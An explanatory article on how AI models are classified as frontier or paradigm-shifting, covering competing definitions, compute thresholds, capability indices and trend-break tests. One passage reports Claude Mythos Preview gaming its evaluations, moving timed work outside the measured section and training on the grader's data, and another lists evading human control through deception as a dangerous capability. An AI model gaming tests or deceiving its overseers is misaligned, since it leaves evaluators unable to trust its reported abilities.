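# How AI models are classified as frontier or paradigm-shifting

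## What does it mean to call a model frontier or paradigm-shifting?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. Developers and governments use the label to single out a small group of models for extra testing, disclosure and oversight. A paradigm-shifting model changes what AI can do or how people build it, rather than only improving on its predecessors' scores. The term "paradigm-shifting" is much less common, and people usually use it alongside "frontier" as if the two meant the same thing.

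"Frontier AI" has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), a policy paper on low-cost AI, lists five uses of the term. Some people define it by comparison with the best models, some by dangerous abilities, some by the amount of computation used in training, and some by a mixture of size, computation and capability, while others dismiss the term as hype. The same model can therefore count as frontier under one definition but not another.

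### Foundation models, training and benchmarks

Frontier models, in most uses of the term, are a subset of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". A large language model that answers questions, translates and writes code is a foundation model, but a system that only composes music is not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, stresses that foundation models take large amounts of data and computation to produce, and that a single one can then power many different applications. Many general-purpose models are far from the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses "generality" to describe the range of tasks a model performs and "frontier" to describe how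 capable it is compared with its contemporaries.

Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model processes an enormous collection of text and code and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This simple exercise produces surprisingly broad abilities. Post-training then shapes how the model uses them. In the classic method, developers first train the model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of its outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict which output they will prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers now often replace the human comparisons with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof-checker accepts a proof.

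Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* cites experiments in which reinforcement learning made models more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but base models did as well or better when given many attempts. On that reading, post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. The same paper also credits current advances at the frontier to reinforcement learning and to extra computation at the time of use. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a model that gets a proof right the first time is, for most purposes, more capable than one that gets it right once in two hundred tries and cannot tell which try was correct. Classifying a model at the end of pre-training may therefore underrate the finished model.

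Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The best result so far on a benchmark is called the "state of the art". A model that scores high does not always do well at real work, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that multiple-choice exams written for people can be a poor guide to what a model can do in actual use.

### What follows from the label

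The consequences of calling a model frontier depend on who applies the label. Laws in the European Union, California and New York impose reporting and transparency duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Governments also test leading models. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had spent two years examining them for abilities in cyber security, biology and chemistry, and for autonomous behaviour, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). Many developers have written frameworks describing the tests and precautions they intend to apply as their models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework.

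Developers sometimes withhold a frontier model from most people because of what it can do. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their latest models to selected companies and organisations in spring 2026 because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restriction gave defenders time to patch those flaws.

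### From dangerous models to the most advanced ones

In an early definition from May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, "loosely" defined a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or resulting mix of abilities. Their reasons for both conditions concern danger, though danger is not part of the definition: a more capable model can do more things, which opens more ways to cause harm, and researchers understand a novel model less well. They also acknowledged that measuring "average capabilities" involves many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

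Two months later it did. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, reserved the term for foundation models, already highly capable, which "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples were:

- helping a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon;
- producing and spreading persuasive disinformation, tailored to each recipient, with little instruction from the user;
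- mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented and catastrophic strength;
- evading human control through deception.

Anderljung and colleagues had to include models that only "could" be dangerous, because many of the precautions they wanted, such as risk assessment before release, only make sense before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Their definition also excludes some systems known to be dangerous. They mention a narrow drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for toxic molecules, which produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Because that system is not a foundation model, they do not count it as frontier AI and would leave it to more targeted rules.

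Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition has a weakness, because a regulator must estimate how dangerous a model is before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some co-authors preferred to define the frontier by the attempt to develop new and broad capabilities, for instance by training with more computation than any model already in use. In mid-2023, the group did not think any broadly capable model yet had sufficiently dangerous abilities, so the class they proposed to regulate had only possible members.

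The "hype" objection to the term "frontier" is that it draws attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms that AI already causes. This was a reasonable complaint when the category had no confirmed members, but it is weaker now that developers restrict models because of their real cyber abilities. The critics are still right that scams, deepfakes and discrimination do not require a frontier model, so rules confined to frontier models will not reach them. Sexton, who favours frontier regulation, makes the same point.

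Governments instead defined frontier models by comparison with the most advanced existing ones. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), published by the British foresight team Technology & Science Insights and Foresight in October 2023, shortly before the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety, uses the government's chosen definition of general-purpose models that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed "today's most advanced models". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a set of voluntary promises. AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has nearly the same definition, but it covers "models or systems" and requires that they "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It also drops the word "today's", perhaps only to tidy the wording.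 The change helps because "today's", read strictly, would have fixed the standard at autumn 2023, and almost any serious model would now meet it.

The Seoul definition of a frontier model leaves danger to the promises that accompany it. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. So a company first asks whether its model is among the most advanced, and only then how dangerous it is. This ordering avoids the circularity in Anderljung and colleagues' definition, but it means the promises do not cover a dangerous model some way behind the leaders.

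### Partnership on AI's tiers and signs

The combined category "paradigm-shifting or frontier" appears to come from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, civil society groups and academics. In October 2023 it published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework for developers. More than 40 institutions took part. The working group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Markus Anderljung and Joslyn Barnhart, the first two names on *Frontier AI Regulation*. The group's definition is nevertheless quite different from the one in that paper.

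A developer using the framework's website picks a type of model and a type of release, and receives a list of recommended practices. There are three types of model:

- **Specialized narrow purpose:** models with tightly constrained abilities, such as music generators.
- **Advanced narrow and general purpose:** models that generate realistic text, images, audio or video, general chatbots, and scientific models in fields where mistakes or misuse could be serious. The examples include GPT-4, Claude, ChatGPT and Llama.
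- **Paradigm-shifting or frontier:** "cutting edge" general-purpose models that significantly advance capabilities across modalities (text, images, sound and so on) compared with the state of the art. The only example is "extremely large multimodal models".

A developer unsure of a model's tier should choose the higher one. More practices apply as the tier rises and as the developer releases the model more widely. According to the original summary of *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2023), all 22 guidelines apply to only one combination, a frontier model that outsiders can reach only through a controlled service. They include publishing testing plans before development starts, giving outside evaluators access, hiring people to attack the model to find failures, reporting incidents, and deciding in advance when to withdraw the model. Partnership on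 AI wanted developers to release frontier models in stages and with restricted access until they had demonstrated adequate safeguards, which is presumably why this combination has the longest list.

Partnership on AI uses four signs to identify a frontier or paradigm-shifting model. It posed them as questions to the developer in 2023, then reworded them in a checklist, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024).

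| Sign | The question in 2023, in paraphrase | The checklist of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Are the model's abilities significantly ahead of the current state of the art? | "Enables capabilities that significantly advance the current state-of-the-art" |
| Scale | Do its parameters or computing resources greatly exceed what is now standard? | "Demonstrates breakthrough scaling in parameters or computational resources beyond current standards" |
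| Self-learning | Is there evidence that it learns by itself to a degree that present AI does not? | "Shows self-learning capabilities exceeding current AI systems" |
| Direct action | Does the provider let it execute commands or act in the real world through released products? | "Enables direct real-world actions beyond passive information processing" |

The way the signs combine also changed. Under the original, a model qualifies if "any" of them apply. Under the checklist, it qualifies if it meets "at least some of these criteria", which could mean one, two or three. Neither version gives a number or a test for any sign. Partnership on AI left developers to decide, for example, how far ahead a model must be to count as significantly ahead. That may be sensible for voluntary advice, but nobody could enforce a rule written this way.

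Capability, scale and self-learning are judged against the present state of the field, so the standard rises as the field advances. Direct action is instead a yes-or-no test of whether a model can execute commands, and the result depends as much on what the provider connects to the model as on the model itself. Under the original "any" rule, a mediocre chatbot with permission to run commands would count as paradigm-shifting. Few products worked like that in 2023, but by May 2026 Sexton could describe agent platforms that let models control a computer, and by no means all of those were frontier models. Direct action alone therefore no longer separates a small group of models from the rest.

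Partnership on AI has changed the framework less than it planned. It took public comments until January 2024 and promised an updated version that spring. In July it instead published a companion document on open models, which developers release for anyone to download. That document extended responsibility to the people who adapt such models, host them and build products on them. In November 2024 Partnership on AI published three checklists, two of them for frontier models, and a blog post, *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, which offered the approach to the EU, then drafting its own code of practice. The tiers did not change, and the website still lists Bard as an example of a chatbot, although Google dropped that name in early 2024.

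Partnership on AI has since worked mostly on other things, though it still lists the guidance among its resources, beside newer reports on agents. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) builds on the guidance and tracks what 13 developers publish about their models' effects after release, but it does not revise the test for which models belong in the top tier.

### Best, new in kind, dangerous

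The word "frontier" combines three separate questions in these definitions: whether a model is among the best, whether it is new in kind, and whether it is dangerous. The Seoul signatories' definition depends only on the first. Partnership on AI leans towards novelty, since a model that merely ties with the leader has not advanced the state of the art. Anderljung and colleagues focus on whether a model is dangerous.

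Whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, counted as frontier depended on the definition. It was among the most advanced models of that year, so it met the British government's definition of frontier AI. Partnership on AI listed it by name in the middle tier, below frontier, alongside ordinary chatbots. Anderljung and colleagues, writing while GPT-4 was in wide use, did not think that deployed foundation models yet posed severe risks to public safety, as they defined them, and advised regulators to worry about the next generation.

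The answers also change over time, though not all at once. GPT-4 is long past being among the best models, and the judgement that no model was dangerous enough no longer holds either. Bommasani and colleagues recount that Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The standard was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Being unable to rule out an ability is weaker than finding that a model has it, but it is almost exactly what Anderljung and colleagues meant by "could".

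The distinction matters because the questions call for different evidence and responses. A model can rank among the best on benchmarks that reveal little about whether it could help build a weapon. A new design may behave safely, but it deserves more scrutiny because evaluators chose their existing tests with older designs in mind. A model with a known dangerous ability needs safeguards even if it is neither new nor especially good at anything else.

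### Relative and fixed definitions

A relative definition compares a model with the best models of the day, so the standard moves with the field. The Seoul text uses a definition of this kind. It is very strict if read literally, because a model slightly behind the leader does not "match" it, and later versions are looser. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. It quotes a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which covers general-purpose models that outperform every model widely deployed for at least twelve months. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) give the loosest recent version in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. They explicitly reject fixed thresholds for size or computation, and they also include the best specialised models, along with agents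 and robots built on frontier models. The toxic-molecule system that Anderljung and colleagues leave out could count as frontier under this definition if it led its field.

The set of frontier models changes quickly. Bommasani and colleagues' examples for March 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1, Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o3. The seven models Sexton named in May 2026 came from some of the same companies, but no model appears on both lists. No legislature could have amended a list that quickly, and a relative definition removes the need to.

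It has two awkward properties, however. The class can never be empty, because some model is always the best, even if it is harmless. And a dangerous model leaves the class once others overtake it, even though its abilities have not changed and people may still be using it.

A fixed definition sets a threshold, either a number or an ability, that stays the same until someone amends it. California's law, for instance, uses 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can work out this figure while still planning the training run, which Anderljung and colleagues thought essential for any rule that covers development as well as release. But the number becomes outdated as better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. A named ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen, becomes outdated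 more slowly, though it still can, since society may improve its defences. But unlike training compute, an ability can't be tested for until the model exists.

Any kind of definition a regulator picks ends up as a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues describe as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds a set value of some quantity. Because most risks rise gradually, a sharp cutoff will misclassify some models. A threshold is over-inclusive when it covers harmless models, whose developers then pay for tests and paperwork that protect nobody, and under-inclusive when it misses dangerous ones. A badly chosen quantity can cause both errors at once. For example, Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law that applied only to developers with many employees could exempt DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a hugely influential model, and cover an established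 firm in another industry that was only trying AI out.

Even with a better measure, moving the threshold to miss fewer models means wrongly including more. Anderljung and colleagues expected any workable definition to include too many models, because a model's abilities were so hard to predict, and they proposed clear exemptions to reduce the problem. They suggested that models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP might be exempt altogether, so that academics and small companies would know the rules didn't apply to them. They estimated that reaching that level would cost about $100 million or more in computation at the prices of the time. But an exemption is also a threshold, so it can miss models that should be covered. For example, they noted that a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and release it openly, and someone else could then train it past the threshold.

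## How can one tell that a model has jumped beyond the state of the art?

Partnership on AI's first sign is abilities significantly ahead of the state of the art. To apply it, an assessor needs a set of tests, a group of models to compare with, and a date for the comparison, since the state of the art changes every few months. Two definitions based on a twelve-month lag at least specify which models to compare with, but they cover models near the front of the field, not only those that have jumped ahead of it.

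### The twelve-month definitions

The Frontier Model Forum's membership definition, given in *Our mission*, requires a new model to beat only models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum made this definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a similar rule, which lets a model or system trail the best by up to a year.

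Suppose Model A was released in January 2025 and scores 60 on an agreed set of tests. Model B, released in July 2025, scores 70, and Model C, released in January 2026, scores 80. If Model D is released in March 2026 and scores 65, it is a frontier model under both definitions, because it beats A, the only one of the three that has been out for a year. Model D stops qualifying in July 2026, because B, which scores higher, will then have been out for a year too.

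The results differ if B's developer keeps it from general use, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their latest models in spring 2026. Under the Forum's wording, B never joins the comparison group because it is not in wide use, so the newcomer stays on the frontier until C's anniversary in January 2027. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares models with the state of the art, which, most naturally read, includes B, but that comparison is possible only if someone outside the company knows how B scored.

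Neither definition names its benchmarks. The Forum accepts "conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments", which seems to let a model qualify through dangerous abilities alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses only a broad suite of general tests, but concedes that a system trained on particular kinds of data could score poorly on those tests and still be dangerous. As one remedy, it suggests adding separate thresholds for specific risks.

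A time lag also makes the size of the class depend on the pace of progress. Few models qualify when progress stalls, because last year's best score is nearly the same as today's, but when progress speeds up, even models far behind the leaders can beat last year's best. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this problem but still prefers to measure abilities, because they bear more directly on risk than spending or computation does. The EU's AI Act also refers to the most advanced models, but it avoids this particular problem because it has no time lag.

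A model can meet either twelve-month definition while trailing the leading model by most of a year, so neither can be used to detect a jump. Detecting one requires measuring how far ahead the model is and estimating how far ahead ordinary progress would have put it.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark can't provide that measure for long. Benchmarks usually become saturated after one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, also by Epoch AI, describes a version based on nearly 40 benchmarks.

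The method comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. Two students who sat different exams are hard to compare, because one exam may have been easier. But if enough other students sat both, the examiner can use their results to work out how much harder one exam was and adjust for it. The index treats models as students and benchmarks as exams. A model rates as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Because each rating depends on the other, a statistical model can estimate them together, much as one solves simultaneous equations.

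Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. With a capability of 150, it should score about 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore much better at separating models close to its own difficulty. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

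Epoch AI sets the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It places every other model relative to those two, with a range of plausible values around each estimate, and includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date or training compute. This matters for finding jumps, because a method that assumed steady progress would tend to smooth them away.

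### Telling a jump from steady progress

Suppose the best score on an index rises by 15 points a year, and new records typically land about 3 points above or below the trend line (the standard deviation). Three months after the last record, a new model scores 10 points higher. The usual pace accounts for 3.75 of those points. The other 6.25 equal about two standard deviations, or five months of ordinary progress.

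That may not be a jump. If records scatter around the line in a bell curve, about one in fifty will land this far above it. Somebody who checks ten releases therefore has about a one-in-six chance of finding at least one such outlier, even if the underlying pace never changes.

The calculation also assumes that the previous record was exactly on the trend line. If it was 3 points below, the new model is only 3.25 points above the trend, because 3 points of its gain made up that shortfall. And if progress had already accelerated to 30 points a year before the new model appeared, 7.5 of its 10 points would be routine.

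A lasting change of pace is better evidence than one outlier. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, describes a way to detect such a change. The analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to those after it, then compares the slopes. The date where the lines meet is the breakpoint. A single breakpoint is a simplification, according to Epoch AI's companion article of the same title, because a real acceleration may build up gradually.

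Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which gets steeper and steeper, to past results on four measures of capability. It then compares how well each curve predicts data that was held back. This is a fairer test than checking which curve fits past results best, since a flexible curve can fit them closely and still predict badly. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

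### The break at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic used the system card for Claude Mythos Preview to introduce a test for a break in trend. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, usually published at release. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index from about 300 models, mostly in Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the two sets of data, so Anthropic's figures can't be compared with the public index.

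For the trend, Anthropic used only its own models, took the best configuration of each, and left out any that did not advance its frontier. It then tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before the latest release. The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on the breakpoint.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an online article about the result, gives the slopes behind those ratios. At one extreme the pace went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and at the other from 15.7 to 67.4. The choice of breakpoint hardly affects the estimate of the old pace but can more than double the estimate of the new one, presumably because so few models come after the break. The evidence that the pace changed is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of the change.

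Anthropic checked whether the finding depended on particular data by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. It also repeated the analysis as of each earlier release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This helps guard against the outlier problem in the invented example. The company's greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because a different but equally reasonable set could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which widened the margin of error.

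One cannot tell from the line alone why it bent. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it kept the details confidential. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cautions that one new data point should barely change the best estimate of a trend, and it offers more mundane explanations. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index, so it may have just caught up. It may also have used far more training compute than usual, which would bring gains forward but could not be kept up. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.

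If Mythos Preview had been a fluke, or a one-off gain from a huge training run, its successors should have drifted back towards the historical line. After five months they had not. In June 2026 Anthropic judged the AI research abilities of the next model, Claude Mythos 5, to be on the expected trend. In September it gave Claude Mythos 5.1 an index score of 161.98, above the historical line but roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 158.20 to 169.00. That is nearly 11 points, or about eight months of progress at the old pace, so the exact position of any one model means little.

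An outside assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found a faster pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, whereas Anthropic had reached a different conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

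This history shows that classifying models by jumps can overlook more capable models. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos Preview, but only Mythos Preview broke the trend on this test. A regulator who reserved extra scrutiny for jumps would have examined Mythos Preview closely but not its stronger successors.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

All these methods depend on benchmarks that the best models still partly fail, and such benchmarks are running out. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had been a standard measure of coding ability, but in February 2026 OpenAI declared it no longer useful because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests it audited marked correct solutions as wrong. A new record could therefore reflect memorization or luck with faulty tests.

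Models have become good at FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Todd had forecast a top score of 32% for the end of 2026, but reported in October that models had already reached 94% by September.

A score like that shows that a model is very capable, but gives little idea of how capable. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of Epoch's formula and an imaginary new model. A score in the benchmark's sensitive range puts the model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4, so the uncertainty is about five times as large. These figures are only illustrative because, according to the article, its assumptions are least reliable near the top of the scale. Combining benchmarks would not help with a model that scored above 90% on all of them, because Epoch AI needs four scores between 10% and 90%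 to place a model.

Anthropic had the same problem with its automated tests of AI research. One task was to make a piece of code run faster, and the company equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. Anthropic concluded that the tests could no longer show that a model's abilities fell short of the level that concerned the company, and it did not run them for Mythos 5.1. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, likewise concluded that such abilities were becoming harder to measure.

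Some of Mythos Preview's attempts also exploited flaws in the tests. In a task that timed a program, it moved the work to code outside the timed section. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded such runs and had people check the top scores. A record score needs the same checks before it can count as evidence of a jump, because successful cheating would also produce an unexpectedly high score.

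Ordinary scores can also understate gains in reliability. Suppose a model gets 97% of a set of easy questions right on a single attempt, but only 85% right every time when an assessor repeats each question with slightly different wording. A later model that raised the second figure to 99% would be far more dependable for unsupervised work, but its score on the usual single-attempt test would rise by only two or three points.

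### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued over sudden jumps well before these indices existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On certain tasks, including some arithmetic, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. If that pattern was real, nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the trend from smaller models, which worried people who wanted to know what a model could do before they trained it.

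Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a five-digit answer to a sum earns a mark only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, that rises to 33%, and at 90% to 59%. The skill improves smoothly while the score appears to jump. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

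Later work supported parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction passed a certain level and then rose, even with scoring that gave partial credit. So scoring explains many apparent jumps, but probably not all.

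The choice of scoring also depends on its purpose. Partial credit is better for forecasting, because it shows progress before a model can complete the task. All-or-nothing scoring is a better measure of danger in cases such as hacking, where an exploit that is 90% correct may be useless to an attacker. What people can do with a model can therefore change abruptly even when its skill improves smoothly.

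### Whether a high score shows that a model is new in kind

A capability index has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts such measures with temperature, where one degree always represents the same difference in heat, and likens Epoch's index to IQ. A rise from 150 to 160 may not represent as much extra ability as a rise from 130 to 140. If it represents less, an upward bend in the index could be partly a product of the scale. Time horizons, which rate a model by how long its tasks would take a person, have a more intuitive unit, but it is also unclear whether going from one hour to two is as large an improvement as going from eight to sixteen.

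A single capability score may also be too simple. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries four separate skills instead, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, which makes no sense if difficulty is a single quantity. A model that was new in kind might well have excellent results where its predecessors failed and mediocre ones elsewhere, and a single index would average out the difference. The gap between each benchmark score and the one the formula predicts would be a better sign. A model of middling overall capability that solved a benchmark far above its level would deserve a closer look than one that did slightly better on everything.

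Measuring one field at a time can reveal such differences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber security benchmarks into a separate index, on which Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can construct exploits, so the lead is in a specific and dangerous skill. It is still a difference of degree, because the trend implies that an ordinary model would have reached the same score about seven months later.

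Reasoning models have a better claim to be new in kind, because developers changed both how they train a model and how it uses computation when answering. Scores began to improve faster after this change, but researchers could identify the cause only because they knew how the models worked. The scores would have looked much the same if developers had instead paid for much larger training runs. Conversely, a model built on a new principle might at first score well below established ones, and neither twelve-month definition would then include it.

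## How is training compute measured, and why is it used to define the frontier?

Partnership on AI's second sign is "breakthrough scaling" in parameters or computing resources. Researchers and regulators usually measure scale by training compute, which reflects both a model's size and the amount of data it processed in training.

### Counting from the model

A language model handles each training token in two steps. In the forward pass it uses its parameters to predict the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations. That makes about six per parameter for every token:

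training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This shortcut omits some work, mainly in the attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to one another and take more computation as the text gets longer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, uses a more detailed calculation for Llama and gets 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The shortcut's result is only about 6% lower, but the shortcut would be less accurate for a model trained mostly on very long texts.

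Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. A model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them for each token needs about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all trillion parameters would make the estimate twenty times too high, so a huge parameter count alone does not show that a model took an unusual amount of computation to train.

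### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second and averages 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The share of peak is the hardest of these numbers to know in advance, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%. The same run would use 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% and 2.3 × 10^26 at 60%, so a developer that had not yet measured this share could not be sure whether the run would cross a threshold of 10^26.

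A chip's peak speed also depends on numerical precision, or how many bits it uses for each number. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit ones. The main accounting proposals count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

One method can be used to check the other. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would have needed about 67 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that the first formula gives. That is plausible, since large training runs usually last two to four months.

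In a comparison of 23 models, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For estimates of 8 × 10^25 and 1.12 × 10^26, the geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10^25.

Sources differ on which method is better. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute calls the model-based method more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation, because it is simple and reveals less about a model's design and data, which developers guard closely. But it counts all the chips' computation together, so it cannot show how much went into a particular technique.

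### What belongs in the total

Both formulas are easy to apply to a single pre-training run. It is harder to decide what else to include.

In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) proposed counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and that companies often fine-tune other developers' models, so measuring every version again would be a heavy burden. They acknowledged that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

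Their point that fine-tuning takes little compute has become less accurate. Pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers have since relied much more on other methods. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training.

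Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, including fine-tuning. They would also count computation that produces training material specific to the model's current state, such as the attempts it generates during reinforcement learning.

The second rule can greatly change the total. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the result took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training step would leave out more than 99% of the computation.

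Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model generates, is more contentious. Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation used to produce it if other models could reuse the data, just as nobody counts the effort that went into human writing. But they note that the AI Act mentions synthetic data generation, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count it unless the data are publicly accessible. A developer could therefore reduce its total by publishing the data, even though the model would be the same. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computation for all 100.

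Discarded training runs are less controversial. The Frontier Model Forum, Erben and colleagues, and the Commission all exclude these runs, although they can use a great deal of computation. The Commission reasons that a failed experiment improves the final model only through what people learn from it.

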